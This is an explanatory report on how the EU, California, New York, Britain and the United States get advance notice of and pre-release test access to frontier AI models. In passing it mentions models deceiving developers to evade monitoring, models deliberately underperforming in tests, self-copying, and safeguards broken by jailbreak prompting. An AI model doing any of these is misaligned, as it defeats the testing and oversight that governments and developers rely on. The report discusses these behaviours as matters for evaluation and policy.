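# Advance notice of frontier AI releases and the time governments have to act on it

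## What a notification window is and who takes part

A notification window is the time between when a government learns that a developer plans to release a new AI model and when the model is released. The term matters mostly for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models roughly as capable as the best in existence, or more capable. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and each has a rough idea of its next model's capabilities well before any outsider does.

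Governments began trying to close that gap in 2023, when Britain founded a state body to test such models. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology described the body's mission as minimising surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI, and noted that developers had no clear channels for sharing information with government. Some channels now exist, but in Britain and the United States they rest mainly on voluntary agreements, so the developer largely decides how many days' notice the government gets.

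### Notice, access, waiting periods and the power to delay

Talk of "early notice" often runs together four different things:

- Notice means telling a government that a model exists or that its release is coming. A letter with a date in it is notice, even if nobody in government ever touches the model.
- Access means letting government testers use the model before release. The days in which they can do so make up the access window. It is often shorter than the notification window, because testers need accounts, secure computers and a version of the model finished enough to be worth testing.
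- A waiting period is a time during which the law forbids the developer to release. It runs by itself. No official has to object, and when it ends the developer may go ahead.
- The power to delay is legal authority to tell a particular developer not to release a particular model, or not yet. Somebody has to decide to use it, and may have to defend the decision in court.

Suppose a company called Halden tells a ministry on 1 March that it will release a model on 31 March. On 11 March it gives the ministry's testers access to the model. On 24 March they find that the model can break into a common kind of hospital software, and they ask Halden to delay the release by a month. Halden instead adds a filter that it considers sufficient and releases the model on 31 March. The ministry had a notification window of 30 days and an access window of 20. It used both sensibly but could not stop the launch,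 since no law required Halden to wait.

A 45-day waiting period from the date of notice would have moved the launch to 15 April at the earliest, regardless of what the testers found. On that date, the ministry could again only have requested a delay, so it needed the power to impose one to be sure of its month.

The main American arrangement puts the government in a position close to the ministry's. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, June 2026), provides for voluntary access of up to 30 days and disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Another law can still give the government power to stop a release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with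 advanced cyber capabilities.

### Why the time before release matters

Developers host most frontier models. A hosted model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves, stay on servers the company controls, and users send requests to those servers. The company can therefore withdraw the model, go back to an older version, close accounts or tighten its filters.

Withdrawing a model, however, does not undo what people have already done with it. If an attacker used the model on its first day to write a program that breaks into a company's network, the program keeps working after the model is withdrawn. A list of previously unknown flaws in widely used software, or laboratory instructions saved to a disk, would also remain usable. Withdrawal also gets harder with time, as customers build products on the model and complain when it disappears.

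Misuse can begin quickly, too. Britain's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed, reported that users with basic prompting techniques broke language models' safeguards immediately, and that more sophisticated techniques took a couple of hours. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Those were early models, so the result is a poor guide to how long a 2026 model's safeguards would hold. But attackers can start on the day of release, and the developer finds out only afterwards.

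Open weights are a harder case because the developer publishes the model's files, and anyone can copy them and run the model on their own machines. The developer cannot see users' requests or cut off their access. The files do not include the filters that ran on the developer's servers, and a user with modest skill can often undo safety training by training the model a little further. Deleting the original download page does not remove existing copies. Since no one can control who has the model after release, testing beforehand has to catch problems that, with a hosted model, monitoring and later corrections could also address. If the length of a window should depend on how much harm a mistake could do, the case for a long window is stronger for open weights than for hosted models.

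An obvious way for a government to use the notification window is to test the model. The AI Safety Institute described several methods. Automated question sets give a broad but shallow picture of what a model can do. Human experts then use the results to decide where to probe the model and try to break its safeguards, a practice known as red-teaming. Other studies compare what people can do with the model's help to what they can do with existing tools such as web search, or measure how well the model acts as an agent, planning and using software with little supervision.

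If the tests find something dangerous, officials can warn the people most exposed to it. The White House order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators who should get better access to defensive tools. Officials can also help to get flaws patched before attackers have the model. The order sets up a clearinghouse for this, led by the Treasury, to find and confirm software vulnerabilities and decide which to fix first. Officials can ask the developer for changes, such as a stronger filter. They can also seek a restricted release, in which only selected organisations, called trusted partners, get the model at first, usually to strengthen their own defences. A restricted release needs either the developer's consent or a legal power.

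These tasks mostly have to be done one after another, so thirty days of access has to cover all of them. Nobody can patch a flaw before a test finds it, and a warning sent before any testing is little more than a guess.

Notice without access still has some value. A testing body can clear its calendar, ask for the developer's own results and alert other agencies, but it cannot check the developer's claims about the model.

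### Testers and regulators

Most of the public bodies that take part before a frontier release are testers rather than regulators. They measure what a model can do and report it, whereas a regulator can give binding orders and punish those who ignore them.

Britain's body is the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It evaluates models before and after release, does research on AI safety and passes information between governments and companies. Its founding paper describes it as "not a regulator". In 2024 the institute said that it does not aim to designate any system as safe and that developers remain responsible for their release decisions. It also said that it lacked the capacity to test every released model, so it chose which to test by estimated risk, based on factors such as the computing power used in training and how widely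 the developer meant to offer the model.

Those statements are old, but recent events are consistent with them. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that UK AISI would not get to test new models from either company. A body with a legal right of access could have invoked that right in response.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the federal government. Its job includes signing voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of national-security risks, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. By May 2026 it had completed more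 than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see the models' underlying capabilities.

CAISI is small and its position has become less settled. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that CAISI received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding, had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that CAISI staff had recently begun reporting informally to the White House. Critics quoted in the article worry that politics could influence CAISI's findings, while others think that closeness to the president might bring more money and attention. CAISI was also renamed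 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after President Trump signed an order in late September 2026. The order tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", as TechRadar explained in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

The June 2026 order brought the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, into the process. In addition to the agency's role in testing, its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", meaning those that pass a classified threshold of cyber capability. The NSA director must consult the National Cyber Director, a White House official who advises the president on cyber policy, among others. The legal label opens a voluntary process and does not forbid a release. Neither official acts as a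 regulator of AI developers.

The European Union's AI Office is a regulator within the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. Through the office, the Commission can demand documents from developers, evaluate models and impose fines. But the Act does not require developers to get the office's approval before releasing a general-purpose model.

### From Bletchley Park to the June 2026 order

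Pre-release testing by governments became an international aim at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. The summit's documents are worded more cautiously than the promise people often remember AI companies making there, which was to let governments test their models before release.

The main text is the chair's statement on testing, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). It lists leaders from ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Union. The companies listed are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The participants "recognised the importance" of working together on testing the next generation of models, and acknowledged that dangerous capabilities should be tested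 before and after deployment. The statement does not set a notice period, require anyone to tell a government about a coming release, or give anyone the power to hold a release back.

It also divides the work in a way that did little to help Britain. Governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries", which for most such models meant the United States. Governments also remain responsible for protecting their citizens wherever companies deploy the models, but they gain no right to see a model before release.

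In the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced a "landmark agreement" under which governments and companies would work together on testing new models "before they are released". He pointed out that China had signed the summit's general declaration on AI risks. The testing statement, however, lists neither China nor any Chinese developers. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, welcomed voluntary commitments but said they would mean little without more accountability.

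Before the summit, a smaller group of companies had made a firmer promise. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had committed to give Britain's AI safety institute pre-release access to their latest models. Meta and Mistral AI, which were publishing open weights at the time, are not among the four, so this more specific commitment did not cover some of the releases that could not be reversed.

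Testing began within months. In an account of its testing work in spring 2024, the AI Security Institute reported that it had already tested one frontier model before deployment. In August 2024 the American institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk noted in *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

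Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain's technology secretary, Kyle (2025), announced the change from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute on 14 February. He told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI on 3 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

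The next push came in spring 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, caused alarm over how well AI could find and exploit weaknesses in software. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework. The White House had finalised the framework by early August, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. It did not publish the text at the time, as CBS News later reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

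## Giving notice: what the law requires developers to report before release

The American framework of 2026 is voluntary, but the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and, from 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act require developers to report frontier models. The European Commission can learn of a model months before its release, while California and New York may not receive the main report until launch day. In all three places, a developer that has filed the required documents can release the model without waiting for officials to read them.

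### The European Union's two-week rule

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The Act classes such a model as one with systemic risk, meaning roughly that its failure or misuse could do harm across the EU.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must then notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks at most. The two weeks run from the day the model meets the threshold or from the day "it becomes known that it will be met", which can be much earlier. According to the Act's preamble, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, training takes considerable planning and developers allocate computing power in advance. On that reasoning, a company that has reserved enough chips for a run above 10^25 operations knows before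 the run begins that the model will meet the threshold, so its two weeks have already started.

The notification must contain enough information to show that the model meets the threshold. Article 52 does not require a launch date or test results, and it does not give the Commission access to the model. The AI Office may therefore know that a large model exists without knowing what it can do or when it will come out.

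A developer can attach arguments that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds them unconvincing, the classification stands. The Commission can also designate a model itself, including after an alert from its scientific panel, and the developer must then wait six months before asking for a reassessment. The article does not require the developer to delay the launch during any of these steps.

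Notice could even arrive after release. If a last round of training pushes a model past 10^25 operations and the developer releases it a week later, the two-week limit for giving notice has not run out. The developer would have to explain why it had not foreseen crossing the threshold, and how waiting a week met the requirement to notify "without delay".

More detail comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers sign it voluntarily, as a way of showing that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk and calls for two documents:

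- The framework describes how a company assesses and limits serious risks across its models. A signatory must adopt it within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The AI Office gets a copy within five business days of its adoption.
- The Model Report covers a single model, including its evaluations, the risks they revealed and the company's reasons for considering those risks acceptable. The AI Office must have it by the time the model goes on the market. The company may send it up to 15 business days late if the office considers the company to be acting in good faith and gets an interim report without delay.

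Developers have to test a model before they have to report the results. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) notes that developers must evaluate a model with systemic risk before first placing it on the market. The developer should therefore have results on launch day that the AI Office may not see in full for another three weeks.

### A calendar for an invented model

Suppose a company called Halden has signed the code and is training its first model of this size. Training passes 10^25 operations on 1 February 2027, and Halden launches the model in the EU four months later, on 1 June.

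- **15 February:** last day to notify the Commission, if Halden learned only on 1 February that the model would cross the threshold. The launch is 106 days away.
- **15 March:** last day to adopt a framework, if Halden notified on 15 February.
- **22 March:** last day to give the AI Office a copy of a framework adopted on 15 March.
- **1 June:** launch day, and the normal deadline for the Model Report.
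- **22 June:** last day for a late Model Report, if the AI Office accepts the delay.

If Halden had booked the computing on 1 December 2026 and knew then how large the run would be, its notice would have been due on 15 December, 168 days before launch. The EU's notification window in this example is therefore long, between 106 and 168 days. But from March to June the AI Office would know only how Halden intends to judge its models. Halden does not have to send it the results for this particular model before 1 June, though the office could use its powers to demand more.

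A company with an existing framework would send even less, since it would have nothing new to adopt. Under the code, a newcomer must wait two weeks between adopting its framework and launching, though it agreed to that wait by signing.

### California: a report on launch day

SB 53 sets its threshold at ten times the EU's. The enacted text, archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

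Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an existing one. The basic report gives only the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses, any general restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

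The company publishes the report on its website. No agency gets an advance copy, so state officials may find out at the same time as everyone else.

The definition of "deploy" may make the report due earlier in some cases. It covers making a model available to a third party for use, but excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Giving government testers access therefore does not count, but letting a bank use the model to find security flaws in its own software probably does. The report would then be due when trusted partners first get the model, possibly weeks before the public.

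California may also learn about a model earlier through confidential summaries that large developers must send to its Office of Emergency Services. These summaries cover any assessments of catastrophic risk from the developers' internal use of their frontier models. They are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. A summary could reveal an unreleased model, but the law does not require it to include a launch date.

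Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Some of these incidents can happen before release, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour. But theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. *The Frontier Act*, a bill in Congress from the Office of Rep. Trahan that has not become law, would drop that condition, so developers would have to report a theft even if nobody had yet come to harm.

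### New York and Illinois

New York's final law closely follows California's SB 53 and has the same launch-day deadline. The two states require nearly identical frameworks and transparency reports, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes them as identical. However, New York's amended text, the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk topic, which SB 53 does not.

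New York is stricter than California in some other ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, rather than 15 days. A large developer needs the agreement of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to replace the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries.

The law also has a filing requirement that works a little like a licence. A large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York only if it has a current disclosure statement on file and pays its share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and does not cover what any particular model can do. The company must renew it every two years or when the details change, but once it is on file, it does not delay the next launch.

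The new office can write further rules, and the statute lets it consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. A requirement to give earlier notice of a release might fit that wording. A rule requiring developers to delay a release would be harder to defend, since the power covers reporting and publication.

Illinois passed a similar transparency law, SB 315, in early 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lists it with SB 53 and RAISE among the transparency laws his company supported. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that such laws were right while the risks were unclear but are no longer enough. He now wants to go further and give governments the power to block dangerous releases.

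### What New York gave up

The version of RAISE that the legislature passed in June 2025 was much stronger than the final law. Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025) reports that, under the bill, a large developer could not release a frontier model whose deployment posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

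An earlier print of the bill, New York State Senate 6953-A, shows how such a ban could work. The attorney general could seek an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. "Deploy" included the developer's own use of the model, except for training and evaluation. A company about to train a model that would make it a large developer would have had to write a safety protocol first and send a redacted copy to the state.

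This would have let a court consider whether a particular model was too dangerous to release. But the attorney general would have needed to know about the launch beforehand to act in time, and the print did not require developers to announce one.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected in her signing memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its whole text with California's law. She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, reached a compromise that used much of California's wording but kept several provisions from the original, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes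 AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The final law no longer contains the ban on dangerous deployments, the annual independent audit or the duty to make unredacted safety protocols available to the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) includes the last two in its account of the December version. The final law is broader in a few respects. Its harm threshold is lower, at more than 50 people. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) also notes that the final law dropped the requirement that the harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

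Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the timeline in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. As of 24 October, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* still listed 1 January 2027 as the reporting rules' effective date.

### Could a court halt a release?

Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act expressly gives courts the power to stop a launch. California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A company counts as large once its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and a $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of that amount.

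These penalties apply only to large frontier developers, although smaller companies that train a model using more than 10^26 operations must also publish a transparency report. Operating in New York without a disclosure statement carries a penalty of $1,000 a day, imposed only after notice and a hearing.

SB 53 provides for injunctions only to protect whistleblowers. An employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger can ask a court for an order against the employer, but that order would not change the model's release date.

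Both laws preserve remedies under other legislation, so an attorney general could argue that launching without the required report is an unlawful business practice and ask for an injunction. Even if a judge agreed, the company could probably end the matter by publishing the report. The laws regulate disclosure, and a frank report that a model is dangerous would satisfy them. A large developer would face greater legal risk if it broke its own published framework by releasing the model, because both laws penalise that too, but the stated remedy is still monetary.

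### The duties compared

| Duty | Models or developers covered | What starts the clock | What goes to whom | Deadline | Must release wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | General-purpose models above 10^25 operations | Crossing the threshold, or knowing that the model will | Proof that the model meets the threshold, to the Commission | Without delay, two weeks at most | No |
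| EU code, framework | Signatories with a systemic-risk model | Notifying the Commission | The company's risk framework, to the AI Office | Adopt within four weeks and at least two weeks before launch; copy within five business days | Two weeks after a first framework |
| EU code, Model Report | Signatories with a systemic-risk model | Launch in the EU | Report on the model and its risks, to the AI Office | Launch day, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | No |
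| SB 53 and RAISE, transparency report | Models above 10^26 operations | First use by outsiders, or a substantial modification | Report on the developer's website, to the public | Launch day | Only until the report is online |
| SB 53 and RAISE, internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | The calendar | Summary of risk assessments, to the state in confidence | Every three months, or another schedule | No |
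| SB 53 and RAISE, incident report | Models above 10^26 operations | Discovering or establishing an incident | Short description, to the state | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York, 24 hours if life is at risk | No |
| RAISE, disclosure statement | Large frontier developers in New York | Developing, deploying or operating a model | Owners and contacts, to the state | Beforehand, then every two years | Only until the company files and pays |
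| Order 14110 (revoked) | Models above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biology | Developing a model or intending to | Training plans, security measures and test results, to the Commerce Department | Ongoing | No |

### The federal duty that came and went

Executive Order 14110, in the last row of the table, is the closest the United States has come to a national duty to give early notice. President Biden signed it on 30 October 2023. Its reporting rules were based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct parts of private industry for national defence. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports (AGORA, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, 2023).

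Companies had to report if they were developing a powerful general-purpose model or showed an intent to do so. They had to describe current and planned training, say who owned and held the model's weights, and explain how they protected the weights from theft. They also had to share red-teaming results, including tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to acquire, could find and exploit software flaws, or could copy itself.

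The order also covered large computing clusters. Their owners had to report the location and computing power of any cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second. At its theoretical peak, such a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations, so knowing where the clusters were would have given the government some idea of who could train a frontier model.

The duty began to take effect about three months later. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, quoted a White House adviser who said the government wanted to know that systems were safe before their public release. Companies had by then agreed on categories of tests but did not have to follow a common standard. The order gave officials no power to hold back a model whose results worried them, and it did not require developers to wait after reporting before they released a model.

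President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Congress did not have to vote, because the duty existed only through a presidential order.

### Which event should start the clock?

The trigger determines which models a government hears about and how early. SB 53 has useful criteria for choosing one. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

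Computing power does fairly well on all of these. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and outsiders can check records from cloud companies and data centres. But it is a crude measure of danger. Developers can get similar abilities from less computing as their methods improve, and distillation, which trains a smaller model with the help of a larger one, can pass on much of the larger model's ability cheaply. The version of RAISE that passed in 2025 covered distilled models if their computing cost more than $5 million, according to the National Law Review. The final version uses only a threshold of 10^26 operations. Order 14110 partly addressed specialised models by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for those trained mainly on biological sequence data.

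Measured capability is closer to what officials care about, but it can only be measured once the model exists, when launch may be weeks away. A weak test can also miss an ability that a better tester would have found. The United States uses a classified threshold of cyber capability for its voluntary process, so a developer cannot fully determine on its own whether a model qualifies. The EU can designate models below its computing threshold, and European Commission guidance lists capability evaluations, access to tools, scalability and the number of users as possible grounds, though the last of these is no help before release.

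A duty to report when training begins gives governments the most time. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to have safety protocols in place before they began training, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Notice at that stage lets a testing body plan its staff and computers. But it provides very little information about the finished model, and some training runs will never lead to a release. A company may also not have to report a powerful model it makes by training an existing one further, unless the law treats that work as a new run.

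The first internal use matters because employees may work with a model for months before customers do, and theft or loss of control can happen in that time. Outsiders cannot easily see when this use begins, and engineers try out checkpoints throughout training, so a legal definition would have to specify where testing ends and use begins. Current law covers this period thinly. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with a notification duty that can begin during training, though the preamble suggests that the early duty applies to models headed for the EU market. A company that keeps a model for internal use has a stronger argument for not notifying regulators. In California and New York, a model released ten weeks after its first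 internal use could reach the public before the next quarterly summary is due.

SB 53 and RAISE use the first outside user as their main trigger. This covers a restricted release to trusted partners, which a trigger based on public launch would miss. It gives governments little extra time when a developer opens a model to everyone at once, and none when the developer releases open weights, because the first download also starts the public release.

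Public launch is the easiest event to verify, but it is the least useful starting point for a notice deadline. A law could instead require notice a set period before launch, such as 30 days. That depends on the developer setting a launch date and keeping to it, and the law would need a rule for what happens if the date moves or the model changes after the developer gives notice.

A workable system probably needs two notices. The developer would send the first when it knows that a training run will pass a computing threshold. It would send the second, with a release date and test results, a fixed number of days before any outsider gets the model for ordinary use. The EU already has something like the first notice. The EU, California and New York do not require the second, although China's filing system for public AI services comes closer to it.

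Updated versions are a problem whichever trigger a law uses. A model that has already crossed 10^25 operations does not cross it again when the developer improves it, and a new tool can make a model more capable without further training. SB 53 and RAISE require a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but large developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide which changes are substantial. A fixed test would be easier to enforce, but if it were too sensitive, officials would receive a notice for every routine update and might overlook an important one.

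Notice rules are even harder to enforce for open-weight models released from abroad. The EU's rules apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and RAISE covers models operating even partly in New York. Both formally cover a foreign laboratory whose files people download and run there, but a laboratory with no staff or assets in either place can ignore the notice rules. Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report large training runs by foreign customers, which would have given the government notice of some of these developers' models. Those rules would not have covered developers training on their own chips overseas, and a government may not learn of their models until they are available to download.

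## Giving access: testing agreements with the British and American institutes

To test a model before release, a government needs access to it as well as advance notice. UK AISI and CAISI get early access through voluntary agreements, and the developer decides most of the practical details. Those details can matter as much as how long the testers have. Testers may learn more from ten days with a nearly finished model without filters than from a month with an early version and a customer's account.

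### What the developer decides

If training finishes late and the launch date doesn't change, testers have less time with the model, even if nobody at the company wanted to hurry them.

Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so testers who want several weeks to test it may have to accept a checkpoint, a version saved during training. If the checkpoint can do something dangerous, the finished model probably can too. Finding no dangerous ability is less conclusive, because later training may add one. Testers can wait for the final version instead, but they may then have only a few days.

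The developer also decides whether to leave the safeguards on. Testers need a version without safeguards to measure what the model can do, which matters if somebody steals it or gets around its protections, and a version with them to measure how hard they are to get around. In December 2026 UK AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a well-defended simulated company network called Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the institute ran both models with their safeguards disabled. The result is therefore good evidence of the models' abilities but weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

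An account with ordinary usage limits could also reach them partway through testing, because the runs are large and testers repeat them to see how often a model succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on that network took 73.1 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and cost $168. The median cost for GPT-6 Astra was $429.

The simplest way to give access is through an interface that lets testers send requests over the internet while the weights stay on the company's servers. But the company may be able to read those requests, and a well-informed question about a weapon can contain secrets. For such tests, officials may want the model on a secure government site. The government then has to guard a copy of the weights, or the developer has to trust a connection it cannot monitor. Theft is a serious worry even without the extra copy. *UK to call for AI security as White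 House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers may show customers only a summary. The full reasoning can help testers tell whether a model recognised that it was in a test or deliberately underperformed. Testers who get only the answers have to infer this from the model's behaviour.

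A developer may want to keep details of testing secret to protect its trade secrets or an unannounced launch, and a government may want to avoid publicising a method of attack. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked which companies had recently given UK AISI early access. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, declined to give a "running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He added that the institute aims to publish its results where those sensitivities allow. Outsiders therefore have no full list of the models the institute has tested, and have to piece one together from company announcements, press reports and the institute's own publications.

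### The American agreements

The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, announced its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. Each memorandum of understanding set up a framework for giving the institute access to "major new models" before and after their public release. The agreements also covered joint research on measuring and reducing risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The memoranda are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

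The announced terms give the companies a lot of discretion over which models they offer for testing and when. NIST did not define a "major" model, so a company could presumably treat an upgrade as minor and release it without offering it for testing. Access the day before launch would also count as access before release.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its earlier partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated memoranda, according to a spokesperson cited in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI therefore had agreements with five companies. Meta appears in neither announcement.

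According to Tom's Hardware, Chris Fall had just taken over as director of CAISI after Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, lost the job within four days.

The 2026 agreements cover evaluations before release, assessments afterwards and other research. Specialists from across government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. NIST says the agreements also "support testing in classified environments". Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the testing will take place in such environments, but NIST's wording also allows for unclassified testing.

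The agreements cover work both before and after release, so CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations does not show how many took place in time to affect a launch. But CAISI sees some models before release, and a company that cared only about appearances would have little reason to remove safeguards for it.

Neither announcement sets a minimum number of days for access or mentions any duty for a company to wait for CAISI's results, act on them or postpone a launch. NIST presented the flexibility of the 2026 agreements as an advantage because it lets CAISI respond quickly as AI advances. Flexibility does have some merit, since training does not always finish on schedule and a small upgrade may need less testing than a new generation of models. But it also lets a company in a hurry cut the testing time without breaking any published term. The June 2026 executive order did introduce a number,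 but access of "up to" 30 days is a maximum rather than a minimum.

These agreements have produced some improvements. In September 2025, NIST (2025) reported that CAISI, working with UK AISI, had helped OpenAI and Anthropic find security problems in their systems, and both companies then publicly described the resulting fixes. This is decent evidence that developers will act on government findings without a legal order. It is weaker evidence that they would act on a finding that would delay a launch, since they already have good commercial reasons to fix security flaws.

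### Britain's access record

Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised Britain access before the United States signed any agreements. By February 2024 the British institute was doing pre-deployment testing, according to *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024), a summary by the trade association techUK.

Press reports in 2024 nevertheless said that companies were not giving the access they had promised. By that spring the institute had reported only one pre-deployment test, which is weak evidence against those reports.

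Access later improved. A question put to Narayan in January 2026 presupposed that Google DeepMind had let UK AISI test Gemini 3 before deployment. Narayan declined to say whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models, so the public got no official answer about those four companies. UK AISI also has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. Anthropic gave the institute access to a Claude Mythos model when it launched in April 2026, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

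Narayan told Parliament, in an answer published on Parallel Parliament, that the institute had tested more than 30 models by 28 April. Like CAISI's total, this number does not show how many of the tests came before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute's pre-deployment work with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, which suggests that by then it was testing models before release more than occasionally.

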